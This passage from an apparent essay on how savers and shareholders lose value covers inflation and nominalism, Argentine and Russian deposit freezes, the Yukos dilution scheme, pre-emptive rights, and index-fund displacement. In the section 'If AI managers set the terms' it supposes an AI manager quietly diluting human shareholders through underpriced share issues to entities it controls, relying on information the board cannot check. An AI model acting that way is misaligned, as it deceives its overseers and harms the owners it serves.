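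Some holders of another Argentine security did better. It paid out when the economy grew fast enough, and the government changed how it measured growth just before a payment would have been due. But English law governed the security, and in 2023 the High Court in London ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. The claimants were investment funds that could afford years of litigation abroad, while a pensioner in Buenos Aires with indexed peso bonds had to rely on Argentine courts.

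### Why courts count units

A saver whose contract has no gold clause or index has to overcome nominalism, the rule that 100 units of money pay a debt of 100, whatever they buy. An early case came from Ireland, where Elizabeth I had issued coins with much less silver. A merchant named Brett owed £100 to a Londoner named Gilbert and offered to pay in the new coins. In 1604 the judges ruled that Gilbert had to accept them.

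Nominalism is often unfair, but the alternatives are hard to run. Under it, both sides know exactly what is owed without arguing about which prices to count. It also helps keep banks solvent, since they owe depositors and collect from borrowers in the same units. A court that doubled the value of deposits and left loans alone would bankrupt the country's banks.

Nominalism also explains why judges rarely treat a loss of value as a taking. In law, a depositor with 100 pesos owns a claim to 100 pesos, not to the goods they could once buy, and the bank still honours that claim after prices double. The loss also falls on everyone who holds money and has many causes besides government policy, so a court would struggle to say how much of it the state had caused. If the court did find a taking, the compensation could easily exceed what the state could raise without printing more money.

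Germany's courts made a major exception after the hyperinflation of 1923. A dollar cost 4.2 marks in 1914 and 4.2 trillion in November 1923. The government's domestic war debt of 154 billion marks was then worth about 15 pfennigs in pre-war money, and a farmer could pay off a mortgage for less than the price of a stamp. For years, German courts had accepted payment in devalued marks on the principle that a mark is a mark. On 28 November 1923, after the government had introduced a new currency, Germany's highest civil court ruled that a lender did not have to release a mortgage in return for worthless paper money. It relied on the duty of good faith in the civil code, which it placed above the currency laws.

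The government considered banning such revaluations. In January 1924 the court's judges warned publicly that they might refuse to apply a ban. In February the government instead allowed creditors 15% of the original gold value of mortgages and some other debts. Two laws of July 1925 set the final terms.

| Claim | Share of original gold value restored |
|---|---|
| Mortgages | 25% |
| Company bonds | 15%, plus a claim on profits for long-term holders |
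| Savings bank deposits | at least 12.5% |
| Government bonds held since before July 1920 | 12.5%, paid by lot over thirty years |
| Government bonds bought later | 2.5%, with payment postponed |
| Ordinary bank deposits | nothing |

Mortgage lenders did best, because the land was still there and its owners could pay, but even they lost three-quarters of what they had lent, and most waited years for the rest. The state repaid a much smaller share of its own debts. People who had sold their bonds in 1922 to buy food got nothing, since the revaluation went to whoever held the claim afterwards, with some allowance for mortgages repaid late in the inflation. The German case shows that a court can set nominalism aside, but the court did so only once the money was worthless, when enforcing the rule would have cancelled almost every debt in the country.

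The European Court of Human Rights held in *Rudzińska v. Poland* (1999) that the right to property does not oblige a state to preserve the purchasing power of money in a bank. It applied the same principle in *Gayduk v. Ukraine* (2002), a case brought by people whose Soviet-era savings had lost almost all their value after independence.

Yet the same court will compensate for inflation when an owner has already lost title. In *Akkuş v. Turkey* (1997), the state had taken a woman's land for a dam and then paid part of the compensation seventeen months late. The state added interest at 30% a year while prices rose by about 70% a year, so the payment lost roughly a third of its value. The court found that Turkey violated her right to property. A saver who lost a third of a deposit in the same seventeen months would have had no claim, because nobody had taken the deposit.

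Depositors have also won where a state kept them from their money altogether. In *Ališić* (2014) the court held Slovenia and Serbia responsible for foreign-currency savings frozen when Yugoslavia broke up, and ordered them to arrange repayment. By then the savers had been waiting more than twenty years. A government would therefore face less legal risk if it let savers withdraw their money freely but reduced what that money could buy.

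### Closing the exits after 1945

Savers who expect little from contracts or courts can still move their money abroad, unless capital controls stop them. Reinhart and Sbrancia argue that exchange controls after the Second World War imposed a "forced home bias" on people and financial institutions, requiring them to keep most of their money at home. Governments also made domestic alternatives to their bonds less attractive by making banks hold large reserves that usually earned no interest and, in some cases, by taxing share transactions. Without such barriers, governments could hardly have saved 1% to 5% of GDP a year at savers' expense.

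Britain's exchange controls lasted from the Second World War until 1979. A resident who wanted foreign shares generally had to buy the currency from another resident who was selling foreign shares, so savers could move money out only as others brought it back. This "investment currency" at times cost over 30% more than the official rate. From 1965 to the end of 1977, sellers of foreign shares also had to exchange a quarter of the proceeds at the official rate. At a 30% premium, they lost about 6% of the sale this way. In the late 1960s, holidaymakers could take only £50 in foreign currency.

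The United States let its citizens send dollars abroad but forbade them to hold gold bullion until the end of 1974. Savers could escape the cap on bank deposit rates most easily at home, by buying Treasury bills, whose yields rose well above the cap in the late 1960s. In 1970 the Treasury raised the smallest bill it sold from $1,000 to $10,000, about a year's income for a typical family, partly to stop savers from moving their money out of banks. The same year the Federal Reserve began to lift the cap on deposits of $100,000 or more. Small savers had to wait until later in the decade, when money-market funds, which pool small sums to buy Treasury bills and large deposits, became popular.

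### Argentina's dollar deposits

In the 1990s Argentina fixed the peso at one dollar, and many people kept accounts in dollars, the steadier currency, at Argentine banks. As the government ran out of money in 2001, depositors began to withdraw their savings. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos or dollars a week and blocked most transfers abroad. The following month it abandoned the fixed exchange rate.

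In February 2002 Argentina's government converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 to the dollar. A $10,000 deposit became 14,000 pesos, worth about $4,000 by the middle of the year, when a dollar cost around 3.5 pesos. The government converted most dollar loans at one to one, so someone who had owed $10,000 now owed 10,000 pesos, or about $2,900. It gave the banks bonds to cover much of the difference between the two rates.

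The loss was smaller when measured in local prices. The government tied the converted deposits to the price index, which was still reliable in 2002, and Argentine prices rose by about 40% that year while the dollar more than tripled against the peso. Depositors who could wait kept much of what their savings could buy in Argentina, but the government had also postponed repayment of many fixed-term deposits, and people who needed cash had to accept whatever terms were available. Someone who had moved $10,000 to Miami before the crisis could buy more than twice as much with it in Buenos Aires at the end of 2002 as at the start.

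Argentine courts helped some depositors a great deal. Judges issued tens of thousands of orders for banks to repay individual savers, often at the market exchange rate. The Supreme Court struck down the freeze on deposits in 2002, upheld the conversion of dollar deposits into pesos in 2004, and in December 2006 settled on 1.40 pesos per dollar, adjusted for inflation, plus 4% interest a year. By then, this was worth about as much as the original dollars. A depositor who sued and could wait five years got nearly everything back, while one who had accepted the government's terms in 2002 and changed the pesos into dollars lost more than half.

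For a time, savers could also get around the freeze by using frozen deposits to buy shares in Buenos Aires, exchanging them for certificates that traded in New York, and selling those for dollars. This got their money out of the country, though often for much less than the face value of their deposits. When Argentina brought back strict currency controls in 2019, people turned to illegal street dealers, who at times charged more than twice the official price for a dollar. The government lifted most of those limits for individuals in April 2025.

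### Russia's type C accounts

Since 2022, Russia has shown that a government can cut owners off from an asset's income while leaving their title intact. When a Russian company owes money to a creditor from a country that Moscow calls "unfriendly", it can pay rubles into a restricted "type C" account in the creditor's name. The creditor needs approval from a government commission to get at the money (Lester 2026, *Russia lifts Type C deposit restrictions for foreign nationals*). The list of unfriendly countries includes the United States, Britain and every member of the European Union.

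Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, earned more than 1 trillion rubles (about $12 billion) in the first half of 2026 and pays out half its profit. According to *How did Sberbank's record dividend end up frozen for Western shareholders?* (Euromaidan Press), about a quarter of its 2024 dividend went into frozen type C accounts, while the Russian state, which owns just over half the bank, collected its part in cash. Western holders can spend the frozen rubles only on Russian taxes, fees and government bonds. The bonds are their only way to earn a return on the money, and the interest is frozen too.

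The accounts held more than 1 trillion rubles at the start of 2024, according to the annual report of Russia's deposit insurer, cited in Free Russia Forum's *Russia has frozen more than a trillion rubles from foreign investors* (2024). The shares and bonds that produced this income are worth much more. The Moscow Times' *Russian Scheme to Draw Foreign Investment Sees No Uptake, Official Says* (2025) reports that Russia's central bank estimated buying back the frozen assets would cost nearly 6 trillion rubles ($71 billion), and that the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow research body, estimated foreign holdings of Russian shares and bonds at $192 billion.

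The Russian government presents the accounts as a response to the freezing of about $300 billion of its reserves abroad. A deputy governor of the central bank has called the foreigners' assets an "exchange fund". But foreign companies that sell their Russian businesses must sell at a 60% discount and pay a 35% exit tax. If the tax applies to the full market value, the seller keeps as little as 5% of that value.

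The restrictions were officially temporary but remain in force. In April 2022 the central bank banned transfers from the brokerage accounts of non-residents from countries Russia deems unfriendly. In September 2026 it extended the ban until April 2027, Interfax reported in *ЦБ продлил ограничения на переводы за рубеж средств недружественных нерезидентов* (2026). A wider ban, which the Bank of Russia (2026) set to run until 7 December 2026, covers companies from those countries and individuals who do not work in Russia.

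Russia's central bank has allowed foreigners' frozen money to pass to Russian investors in asset swaps, according to Reuters' *Russia allows transfers from foreigners' blocked accounts as part of asset swaps* (2025). Russia also offers foreigners a new "In" account with a guarantee against freezing. Nobody had applied for one by September 2025. By May 2026 foreigners had opened "several", according to a deputy finance minister quoted in Interfax's *Non-residents open several 'In' type accounts* (2026).

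The share price of one London-listed fund gives an idea of how investors value frozen shares that the fund still legally owns. In October 2025, JPMorgan Emerging Europe, Middle East & Africa Securities valued its Russian investments at 5.7% of its portfolio and doubted that it would ever realise even that. Yet its own shares traded at more than three times the stated value of everything it owned. If the whole premium reflected hopes that Russia would one day honour the fund's title, which it had never cancelled, buyers valued the Russian shares at about forty times the fund's figure.

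That chance is shrinking in the courts. VTB, a Russian bank, has sued the fund and eight J.P. Morgan companies for $439 million. According to the fund's announcement *Russian Court Order* (2025), VTB asked the court to let it keep the dividends due on its shares held through JPMorgan and count them towards its claim. Fabrichnaya and Marrow reported for Reuters on a draft law that would let Russia confiscate foreign property if other states confiscated Russian assets. Under the international test for indirect expropriation, these shareholders already have a better case than any depositor hurt by inflation, because they can't enjoy their property or freely dispose of it.

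The rules briefly affected ordinary savers in 2026, after a decree of 1 June extended the type C procedure to bank deposits. According to the advisory firm B1's *PAS Messenger*, the procedure was supposed to apply when a bank owed a customer more than 10 million rubles (about $120,000) in a month. Several banks froze much smaller balances. BlackSeaNews' *РФ стала блокувати рахунки громадян «недружніх» країн* reports that those affected included ethnic Russians who had moved to Russia from the West and foreigners who had come in search of "traditional" values.

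The central bank narrowed the rule in July, and on 4 August President Putin exempted foreign individuals and let them recover the rubles. The episode lasted 64 days, according to IMI Daily's *Russia Removes Deposit Restrictions on Foreign Individuals*. The rule still covers foreign companies' deposits, except those belonging to a branch registered in Russia, and Western shareholders have been waiting for more than four years.

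### Who gets out

Economists have long argued about whether capital controls work, and these cases support both sides. Argentines found ways around theirs, yet British and American savers earned poor real returns for decades. Controls can work even when some people evade them, because a government only has to make moving money abroad less attractive than keeping it at home for most people.

Suppose a policy takes 2% of savings a year, and moving money abroad costs a flat $5,000 in fees, travel and legal advice. Someone with $1 million would recover that cost in about three months, but someone with $10,000 would need 34 years. A small saver may therefore understand the policy well and still be right to leave the money where it is.

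Official limits often favour the rich in the same way. Until December 2025, when the central bank removed the limit for them, Russians could send up to $1 million a month abroad through banks (The Moscow Times, 2025). Very few households could have reached that limit. People with foreign-currency deposits from before 9 March 2022 can still withdraw no more than $10,000 in foreign cash and must take the rest in rubles, under a rule that now runs until March 2027 (Bank of Russia, 2026). The central bank says sanctions prevent it from buying banknotes. That is probably true, but depositors who had already opened accounts abroad didn't need banknotes.

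Many Russians had moved money abroad. They held 5.98 trillion rubles ($76 billion) in foreign banks at the start of 2026, according to TASS. The figure is only a rough guide, because the central bank records what people have transferred, not what they still hold. Some of the money has come back. The Moscow Times' *Russians Bring Money Home Despite Easing of Capital Controls* (2025) puts the net return at more than 216 billion rubles in the first ten months of 2025. People may be more willing to bring money home when they believe they can take it out again.

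Argentines with money in Miami had little to gain from fighting the freeze in Buenos Aires. Retired AIs that had moved their savings abroad before a freeze would also have little to gain from fighting it, unless other governments stopped them from moving money out too.

Wealth and good advice don't always help, though. The owners stuck in type C accounts include some of the best-informed investors in the world, while a Russian engineer with an account in Kazakhstan could move money quite easily. The investors tried to leave too late, and they were foreigners whom Moscow had no need to please. Most of them had bought Russian shares partly to spread their risks beyond their own countries, much as Russia's central bank had done with the $300 billion of reserves it kept in the West.

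## When a company issues new shares

Foreign shareholders were losing money in Russia long before 2022. In the 1990s, a Russian company's managers could make its existing shares almost worthless by issuing new ones to themselves.

When a company issues new shares, an existing owner's fraction of the company falls unless she buys enough of the new shares to maintain it. Her voting power usually falls too, although some companies issue shares that carry no votes. Each share she holds loses value only if the company sells the new ones for less than they are worth.

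### What each old share loses

Suppose a company has n shares worth v each and sells m new ones at price p. It was worth nv before the sale, and the buyers' cash adds mp. Each of the n + m shares is now worth (nv + mp) ÷ (n + m). Subtracting this from v gives

**loss per old share = m(v − p) ÷ (n + m)**

If a company with 100 shares worth $10 each sells 100 new ones at $2, it ends up worth $1,200 with 200 shares, so each is worth $6. The old owners lose $400 in total, which goes to the buyers, who paid $200 for shares worth $600.

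If the buyers had paid $10 a share, the company would be worth $2,000 and each share would still be worth $10. An owner with ten shares would have 5% of the votes instead of 10%, but their shares would still be worth $100, as long as the managers didn't waste the cash.

Buyers who already own shares bear part of the loss. Insiders with 51 of the original 100 shares who bought the whole issue at $2 would lose $204 on their old shares and gain $400 on the new ones. Their net gain of $196 equals the other owners' loss. Insiders who controlled the company but owned almost none of it before the issue would keep nearly all of the $400, so they would have the strongest temptation to issue shares this way.

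### Who gets shares cheaply

Fox and Heller's *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes* (2000) calls such share issues a diversion of claims, because insiders leave the company's assets intact and take a larger part of its earnings. It quotes an investor who thought 51% of a Russian company gave its owner "a license to steal from the remaining 49%".

In late 1997, insiders at the Russian oil company Sidanko arranged for it to offer them convertible bonds for almost nothing. Converting the bonds into shares would have tripled the number of shares, so each existing share would have lost about two-thirds of its value. Russia's securities regulator blocked the plan, which was a rare step according to Fox and Heller, who had advised some of the minority shareholders.

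Convertible bonds are usually a legitimate way for a company to borrow. The lender accepts low interest in return for the right to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. If the share price rises to three times that fixed price, the company has to issue shares at a third of their value. Mowshowitz (2026) attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion at the AI company Anthropic to convertible notes, which became more valuable as its stock rose (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The lenders had taken a risk, so whether such a deal is fair depends on what the right to buy shares was worth when the company granted it.

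Desperate companies get worse terms, and some lenders insist on converting their loans into shares at a discount to the market price at the time of conversion. At a 20% discount, a $100 loan converts into 12.5 shares when the price is $10 and 62.5 when it is $2. Each conversion can push the price down, so that the next one yields more shares for the same amount of debt.

Even a very low price may be fair in a rescue, because v is then what the shares would be worth without the rescue. In September 2008 the US government lent the insurer AIG $85 billion and took almost 80% of its stock. A federal judge ruled in 2015 that the government had no authority to demand the stock, but awarded the shareholders nothing because their shares would have been worthless in bankruptcy. An appeals court later threw out the ruling because the claim belonged to AIG itself. In John Perry's gold bond case, too,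 the court had found a broken promise but no loss that it would recognise.

Managers and staff often receive shares as part of their pay, in which case p is the value of the work they do in return. If a company issues 3% more shares to staff each year, an outside owner's fraction of the company falls by about a quarter in ten years. This costs her money only if the staff would have done the same work for less.

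A company can also issue shares in a way that dilutes one particular shareholder. A poison pill lets every shareholder except a hostile bidder buy new shares cheaply. If the bidder owns 20 of the 100 shares in the example, and the other owners buy one new share at $2 for each share they hold, the bidder's stake falls from $200 to $129. According to Ganor (2014), a pill helped Yahoo's managers defeat a takeover by Microsoft, and pills can stop bids that the shareholders would welcome.

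### The Yukos share issues of 1999

Mikhail Khodorkovsky won control of 78% of the Russian oil company Yukos in 1995 for $309 million. Yukos controlled three main production companies, which also had outside shareholders. The American manufacturer Kenneth Dart owned 12.9% of one, Yuganskneftegaz. *Russian evolution* (Lanchner, 2002) describes how Khodorkovsky used Yukos's votes in March 1999 to authorise huge share issues at all three.

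| | New shares per 100 existing shares | What a 10% stake would have become |
|---|---|---|
| Tomskneft | 300 | 2.5% |
| Samaraneftegaz | 179 | 3.6% |
| Yuganskneftegaz | more than 100 | less than 5% |

Dart's 12.9% stake would have fallen below 6.5%. The planned buyers were 13 offshore companies, in places from the Isle of Man to the Pacific island of Niue. They were to pay with other Yukos subsidiaries' IOUs, which were not due for four years. If the IOUs had proved worthless, each Tomskneft share would have lost three-quarters of its value.

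At one subsidiary, minority shareholders might have gathered the 25% of votes needed to block the share issue. But a judge ruled that holders who all planned to vote the same way must be acting together, and were breaking antitrust law by not registering as a group. Fox and Heller report that nobody invited the shareholders to the hearing. Another judge later allowed them to vote at one of the meetings, but this had no effect. Investors also complained, according to *Yukos Oil* (Yousef-Martinek, Minder and Rabimov, 2003), that the company had moved meetings 300 miles at the last minute.

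Dmitry Vasilyev, who ran the securities regulator, tried to investigate. A Yukos vice president accused him of slandering the company, and prosecutors did not help him. He resigned rather than approve the new share issues.

Yukos never carried out the share issues, but the threat of dilution was enough to make the other shareholders part with their shares. Dart sold his for an undisclosed sum, other investors gave up and exchanged theirs for Yukos stock on poor terms, and Khodorkovsky cancelled the issues once he had full ownership.

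The plan also frightened Yukos's own shareholders, because the new shares would have diluted the parent company's stake too. A parent's 51% stake in Tomskneft would have shrunk to about 13%. Three foreign banks held 30.5% of Yukos as security for a $236 million loan on which Khodorkovsky's bank had defaulted. They sold the stake at a loss, and Khodorkovsky bought back more than half of it. Yukos denied controlling the offshore companies and said they had agreed to return the shares by the end of the year.

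Khodorkovsky told Lanchner that he had been trying to save the company. Yukos owed almost $3 billion, its output had been falling by 15% a year and its workers had gone six months without pay. In his view, Dart and others were holding up a necessary merger by demanding too much. That may be why he wanted full ownership, but it doesn't explain the terms of the share issues, because selling shares for four-year IOUs would have brought in no cash to pay debts or wages.

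Investors who accepted Yukos stock reportedly did better than Dart. The stock rose from 10 cents in mid-1999 to about $9 in September 2002. But they had to sell in time, because the Russian state auctioned off Yuganskneftegaz in 2004 over tax claims and Yukos collapsed.

Many foreign funds had bought Russian shares at prices that already allowed for such behaviour. In the mid-1990s the stock market valued a barrel of oil in the ground at about a twentieth as much if a Russian company owned it. The original owners had no such discount. Russia had 40 million small shareholders in July 1994, many of them citizens who had received shares through privatisation vouchers. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), who had supported rapid mass privatisation, concluded that it tends to produce massive self-dealing unless a country already has good ways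 to control self-dealing.

### The right to buy first

The oldest defence against cheap share issues is a pre-emptive right, which lets existing shareholders buy new shares before anyone else, in proportion to what they own. In the example, an owner with ten shares worth $100 could buy ten more for $20. She would then own 20 shares worth $6 each, or $120, and would have lost nothing. If she did not buy, her ten shares would fall in value to $60.

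An owner without $20 to spare may be able to sell her rights instead. Each right lets the buyer pay $2 for a share worth $6, so it is worth $4, and selling all ten makes up for her loss. But some companies issue rights that holders cannot sell, and an owner who never opens the letter may get nothing. Index-fund investors have an advantage because the fund's manager will normally use or sell the rights for them.

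Laws protecting shareholders also have to work in practice. Vasilyev notes in *Corporate Governance in Russia* that Russian shareholders gained a pre-emptive right in 1995, but that enforcement of shareholder protections was very weak. By contrast, after Bulgaria strengthened its rules in 2002, small shareholders began to take part equally in new share issues, which had previously diluted them severely. Share valuations at the companies most prone to such abuse more than doubled relative to those at safer companies.

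Even where courts enforce preemptive rights, an owner may not know whether to use them. Fried and Spamann (2020), in *Cheap-stock tunneling around preemptive rights*, show that when only insiders know what the shares are worth, outsiders can lose whether they buy or not. Suppose a company has 100 shares, 51 of them owned by insiders, and offers one new share at $5 for each old one. Only the insiders know whether the old shares are worth $10 or $2 each. If they are worth $10, the insiders buy, and if the outsiders all stay out, they lose about $1.69 on each share they own. If they are worth $2, the insiders can stay out, and if the outsiders all buy, they will have paid $5 for shares worth about $3.

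Pre-emptive rights do stop the crudest cases, such as an offer at 10 cents, which everyone would recognise as cheap in either case. But courts can give too much weight to an offer being open to everyone. Fried (2021), in *Rights Offers and Delaware Law*, argues that judges in Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, often regard such offers as equal treatment, which makes it hard for owners who did not buy to win a claim. He shows that insiders can use these offers to sell themselves cheap securities even when outsiders are sophisticated and have plenty of cash.

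### Anti-dilution clauses

Investors in private companies often negotiate further protection. Fried and Spamann list caps on new issues, supermajority votes and vetoes. Venture capital funds also commonly get an anti-dilution clause, which gives them extra shares if the company later sells stock for less than they paid.

Suppose a fund paid $10 each for 20 of the 100 shares in the example, and the company then sells 100 new shares at $2. A full-ratchet clause treats the fund as if it had paid $2 a share, so its $200 converts into 100 shares. The more common weighted-average clause uses a price between the old and new ones, here $6, which gives the fund about 33 shares.

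| Clause | Value of the fund's stake | Value of each ordinary share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | $6.00 |
| Weighted average | $188 | $5.63 |
| Full ratchet | $429 | $4.29 |

The company is worth $1,200 in every row, so the clause shifts the loss to shareholders without such a clause, usually founders and staff and sometimes small investors. The full ratchet more than doubles the value of the fund's stake compared with before the cheap sale. Someone who buys ordinary shares through a broker cannot negotiate this protection.

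### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave the charity that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, 26% of the company. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) still gives that figure, but OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all the money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake fell to about 22%.

The Foundation would have lost no money in that sale. It would have owned 26% of a company worth $730 billion before the cash arrived and 22% of one worth $852 billion afterwards, about $190 billion in either case. It would also have kept control, because it appoints OpenAI's board whatever its percentage.

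The Foundation would have needed nearly $32 billion to keep its 26% stake. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values its OpenAI shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. These holdings make it America's largest charity, but it can't use its existing shares to buy new ones without selling some. Under the terms announced in 2025, it will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This partly protects the Foundation if OpenAI does extremely well, but not if OpenAI issues shares at low prices in the meantime.

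In July, Deutscher (2026) covered reports of discussions about giving the US government a stake in OpenAI (*OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). If OpenAI issued new shares for the 5% stake and received nothing for them, every existing owner would lose 5% of the value of their holding, or about $9.5 billion for the Foundation at the March valuation.

Anthropic separates votes from ownership more completely. Its October 2026 filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, creates five classes of stock, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Through a company, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, and issuing new shares cannot dilute that percentage. A separate trust elects most of the board. The public's shares carry at most 49.9% of the vote,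 no matter how many are sold, and Anthropic warns in the filing that their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

Judging by the share counts in the filing, the founders also own about 10% of Anthropic as ordinary shares. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but 50.1% of the vote. They would then bear only about 2% of the loss if the company sold new shares too cheaply, so ordinary shareholders would have to rely on the founders' intentions, the trust's directors and the courts for protection.

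Public investors have seldom done worse for accepting such terms. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. This may be because strong companies are better able to insist on unequal votes, but the record is consistent with the Victorian evidence that shareholders can be rich without having power over the company.

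Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 also seems to have cost its existing owners little. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, and that its shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November. If it sold all the new shares at the offer price of $83, the buyers had gained about $8 billion by then, roughly half of one percent of the company's value.

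Even when new shares sell at full price, a buyer that also supplies the company could gain at other shareholders' expense by overcharging for what it supplies. Google and Broadcom, which supply Anthropic with computing equipment, bought some of the new stock. Nothing suggests that either company has overcharged, but an investor who checked only the price of the new shares would not notice if one had.

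### If AI managers set the terms

An AI manager could move value away from human shareholders by subtler means than the Yukos plan. If it issued 1% more shares every month at 10% below their value, an owner who bought none would have 30% of her original fraction of the company after ten years. She would have lost only about 11% of the value of her shares, or 1.2% a year, and each issue would look like ordinary fundraising.

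Existing rules would restrict some of this. Nasdaq generally requires a shareholder vote before a company privately sells discounted stock equal to 20% or more of its existing shares, and it can count related sales together. Ganor points to another limit, the maximum number of shares a company's charter authorises. Shareholders normally have to approve any increase. At a company like Anthropic, however, whoever controlled the founders' share could decide such votes and approve an increase even if every other shareholder objected.

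Delaware law also requires directors to be human, so people would still have to approve a new issue and could face lawsuits over it. But they might approve it on the advice of the AI system that proposed it. The danger that Fried and Spamann describe depends on how much better insiders know the company's value than outsiders do. An AI system that ran every part of a business would have far more information than the board, and could price new shares too low without anyone else being able to tell. Shareholders could use their own AI systems to check the price, but those systems would need honest information from inside the company.

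The cheap shares would also need a buyer. As long as the law does not let AI systems own stock, an AI manager could issue the shares to other companies it ran, much as Yukos planned to use offshore companies. If AI systems could own stock, they might receive it as pay, and shareholders would have to judge whether their work was worth the shares. A version of the poison pill could offer cheap shares to everyone except human owners. Courts allow such discrimination only as a reasonable response to a threat, so human owners could challenge it more easily than many small share issues on terms that looked fair.

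The strongest protection at present may be that AI companies need investors. Fox and Heller point out that a company that cheats its shareholders finds it harder to sell stock again, and makes investors warier of other companies under the same laws. Khodorkovsky began to treat shareholders well once he wanted to list Yukos in New York and sell part of his own stake. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate, so it cannot risk frightening investors away. An AI-run company that paid for its growth out of profits would not depend on investors in this way.

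## When growth goes to new companies that passive investors do not own

A company that never sells shares to the public cannot dilute an index-fund investor, but it can still reduce her share of all corporate profits by taking a growing part of them.

### Why owning the whole market is not enough

Passive investors can own part of each new company through an index fund that holds the entire stock market, since the fund buys shares in new companies when they list. But unless its investors add savings, the fund has to sell some of its shares in older companies to pay for the new ones.

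Suppose a saver owns 1% of a $980,000 stock market through an index fund, a holding worth $9,800. New companies worth $20,000 in total then list. To match the market again, her fund sells $196 of her old shares and buys $196 of new ones. She still has $9,800, but she now owns 0.98% of the market instead of 1%.

Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015), in *Drifting apart*, built a model of this process. Each year new companies take a fraction of the economy's output, and older companies keep the rest. If u is the displacement rate, then

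**growth of existing companies' dividends = growth of all dividends − u**

The rates are logarithmic, which makes little difference when they are small. In the model, each year's successful new companies go to a few lucky people, and nobody can sell a claim on a company they have not yet founded. Most people therefore lose a little from each wave of new companies, while a few become very rich.

One way to measure u is to use the divisor that index publishers maintain. A publisher calculates an index by dividing the total value of its companies by this divisor, which works like a count of the index's own shares. When new companies join, the publisher raises the divisor so that the value they add does not count as a gain for existing investors. In the example, the divisor would rise by about 2%.

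Gârleanu and colleagues compared the dividends per share of the S&P 500 with all dividends in the American economy over roughly the 50 years to 2012. Dividends per share grew about 2% a year more slowly, mostly because new companies kept joining the index. At that rate, an investor's share of all dividends halves in 35 years and falls to about 13% of its starting level in a century. If all dividends grow by 4% a year after inflation, hers still double in 35 years, while the total quadruples.

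The 2% figure is only a rough measure of displacement, since a company may join an index long after its founding. In the standard academic database of American share prices, the divisor jumped by around 6% in 1962 and 11% in 1972 because the database began to cover two more exchanges. Share issues and buybacks by existing companies also change the divisor, and had a large effect in the late 1980s and late 2000s.

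The figure also assumes that the investor spends all her dividends. If her fund pays 3% a year and she reinvests two-thirds of it, her holding grows as fast as the divisor, so her share of the market stays the same. Displacement is therefore hardest on people who live off their dividends, as most people would have to if AI did most of the work.

A share is a claim only on companies that already exist, so buyers who expect displacement pay less for it. Gârleanu and colleagues estimate that about a third of the extra return on American shares over safe assets between 1966 and 2012 was compensation for the risk of displacement. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that investors are partly compensated for ordinary displacement. They would not be compensated for a sudden acceleration that was not reflected in share prices.

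### What innovators keep

Shareholders can miss part of the gain from a new idea even when they own the company that uses it. In the model in *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018), inventors sell their ideas to companies and keep a fraction η of each new project's value. They cannot sell claims on their future ideas, so other people cannot buy a stake in advance. "Inventors" here includes founders, skilled staff, venture capitalists, executives and anyone else who shares the gains without holding the company's publicly traded securities.

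Suppose a new project is worth $100 million after its costs, and η is 40%. Shareholders gain $60 million. If the project also reduces the value of older projects by $70 million, shareholders as a group lose $10 million, even though the project creates $30 million of value overall. An investor who owned every listed company would therefore be worse off.

How much a new technology harms older projects depends on its type. Kogan and colleagues distinguish improvements that make all existing capital more productive from those available only in new equipment. AI software that made today's factories more efficient would raise their owners' profits, while a new kind of robot factory could put those factories out of business.

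To test the model, Kogan and colleagues estimated the value of new ideas from the rise in companies' share prices when they received patents. When that value rose, the stock market as a whole tended to earn lower returns, and income and wealth inequality tended to increase. The data cover only part of what inventors gain, because they leave out private companies' patents and unpatented ideas. The 2% dividend gap also leaves out much of that gain, because companies pay salaries and bonuses before dividends.

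### What index funds lose by buying new shares

Index funds also tend to buy new shares at bad prices. *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?* (Sammon and Shim, 2024) found that when index funds are buying, the main sellers are the companies that issue the shares, which supply almost one new share for each share the funds buy. Most of these shares seem to come from stock that companies give their staff as pay.

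Swedroe's *The Hidden Costs of Index Replication* quotes another study by Sammon and Shim, which found that companies list and issue shares when prices are high and buy them back when prices are low. An index fund automatically takes the other side of these trades, so it buys high and sells low. According to Alpha Architect's summary of the study, index funds would have earned about 0.25% more a year between 1981 and 2023 if their indexes had adjusted once a year instead of every quarter.

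Over 35 years, a cost of 0.25% a year would leave an investor with about 8% less money, whereas displacement of 2% a year would halve her share of all dividends. Other estimates of what funds lose on new shares sound larger because they cover a single purchase. *On the hidden costs of passive investing* (Tasitsiomi, 2025) found that a fund that waits until the day a company joins its index pays several percent more for the shares than one that buys gradually. If the company makes up 0.5% of the fund, paying 3% more for its shares costs investors only 0.015% of their money.

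Some of these costs have also fallen. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2024) found that shares joining the S&P 500 jumped by an average of 7.4% in the 1990s, but by less than 1% over the most recent decade. Better trading could save investors a little more, but it could not give them the growth that took place before a company listed.

### If AI speeds up displacement

AI could raise both economic growth and the displacement rate. The table uses the formula of Gârleanu and colleagues to show what would happen to an investor who spends her dividends. Apart from the 2% displacement rate, the figures are invented.

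| Yearly growth of all dividends | Displacement rate | Her dividends after 20 years | Her share of all dividends, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 1.5 times as large | 67% |
| 15% | 2% | 13 times as large | 67% |
| 15% | 10% | 2.7 times as large | 14% |
| 15% | 20% | 0.4 times as large | 2% |

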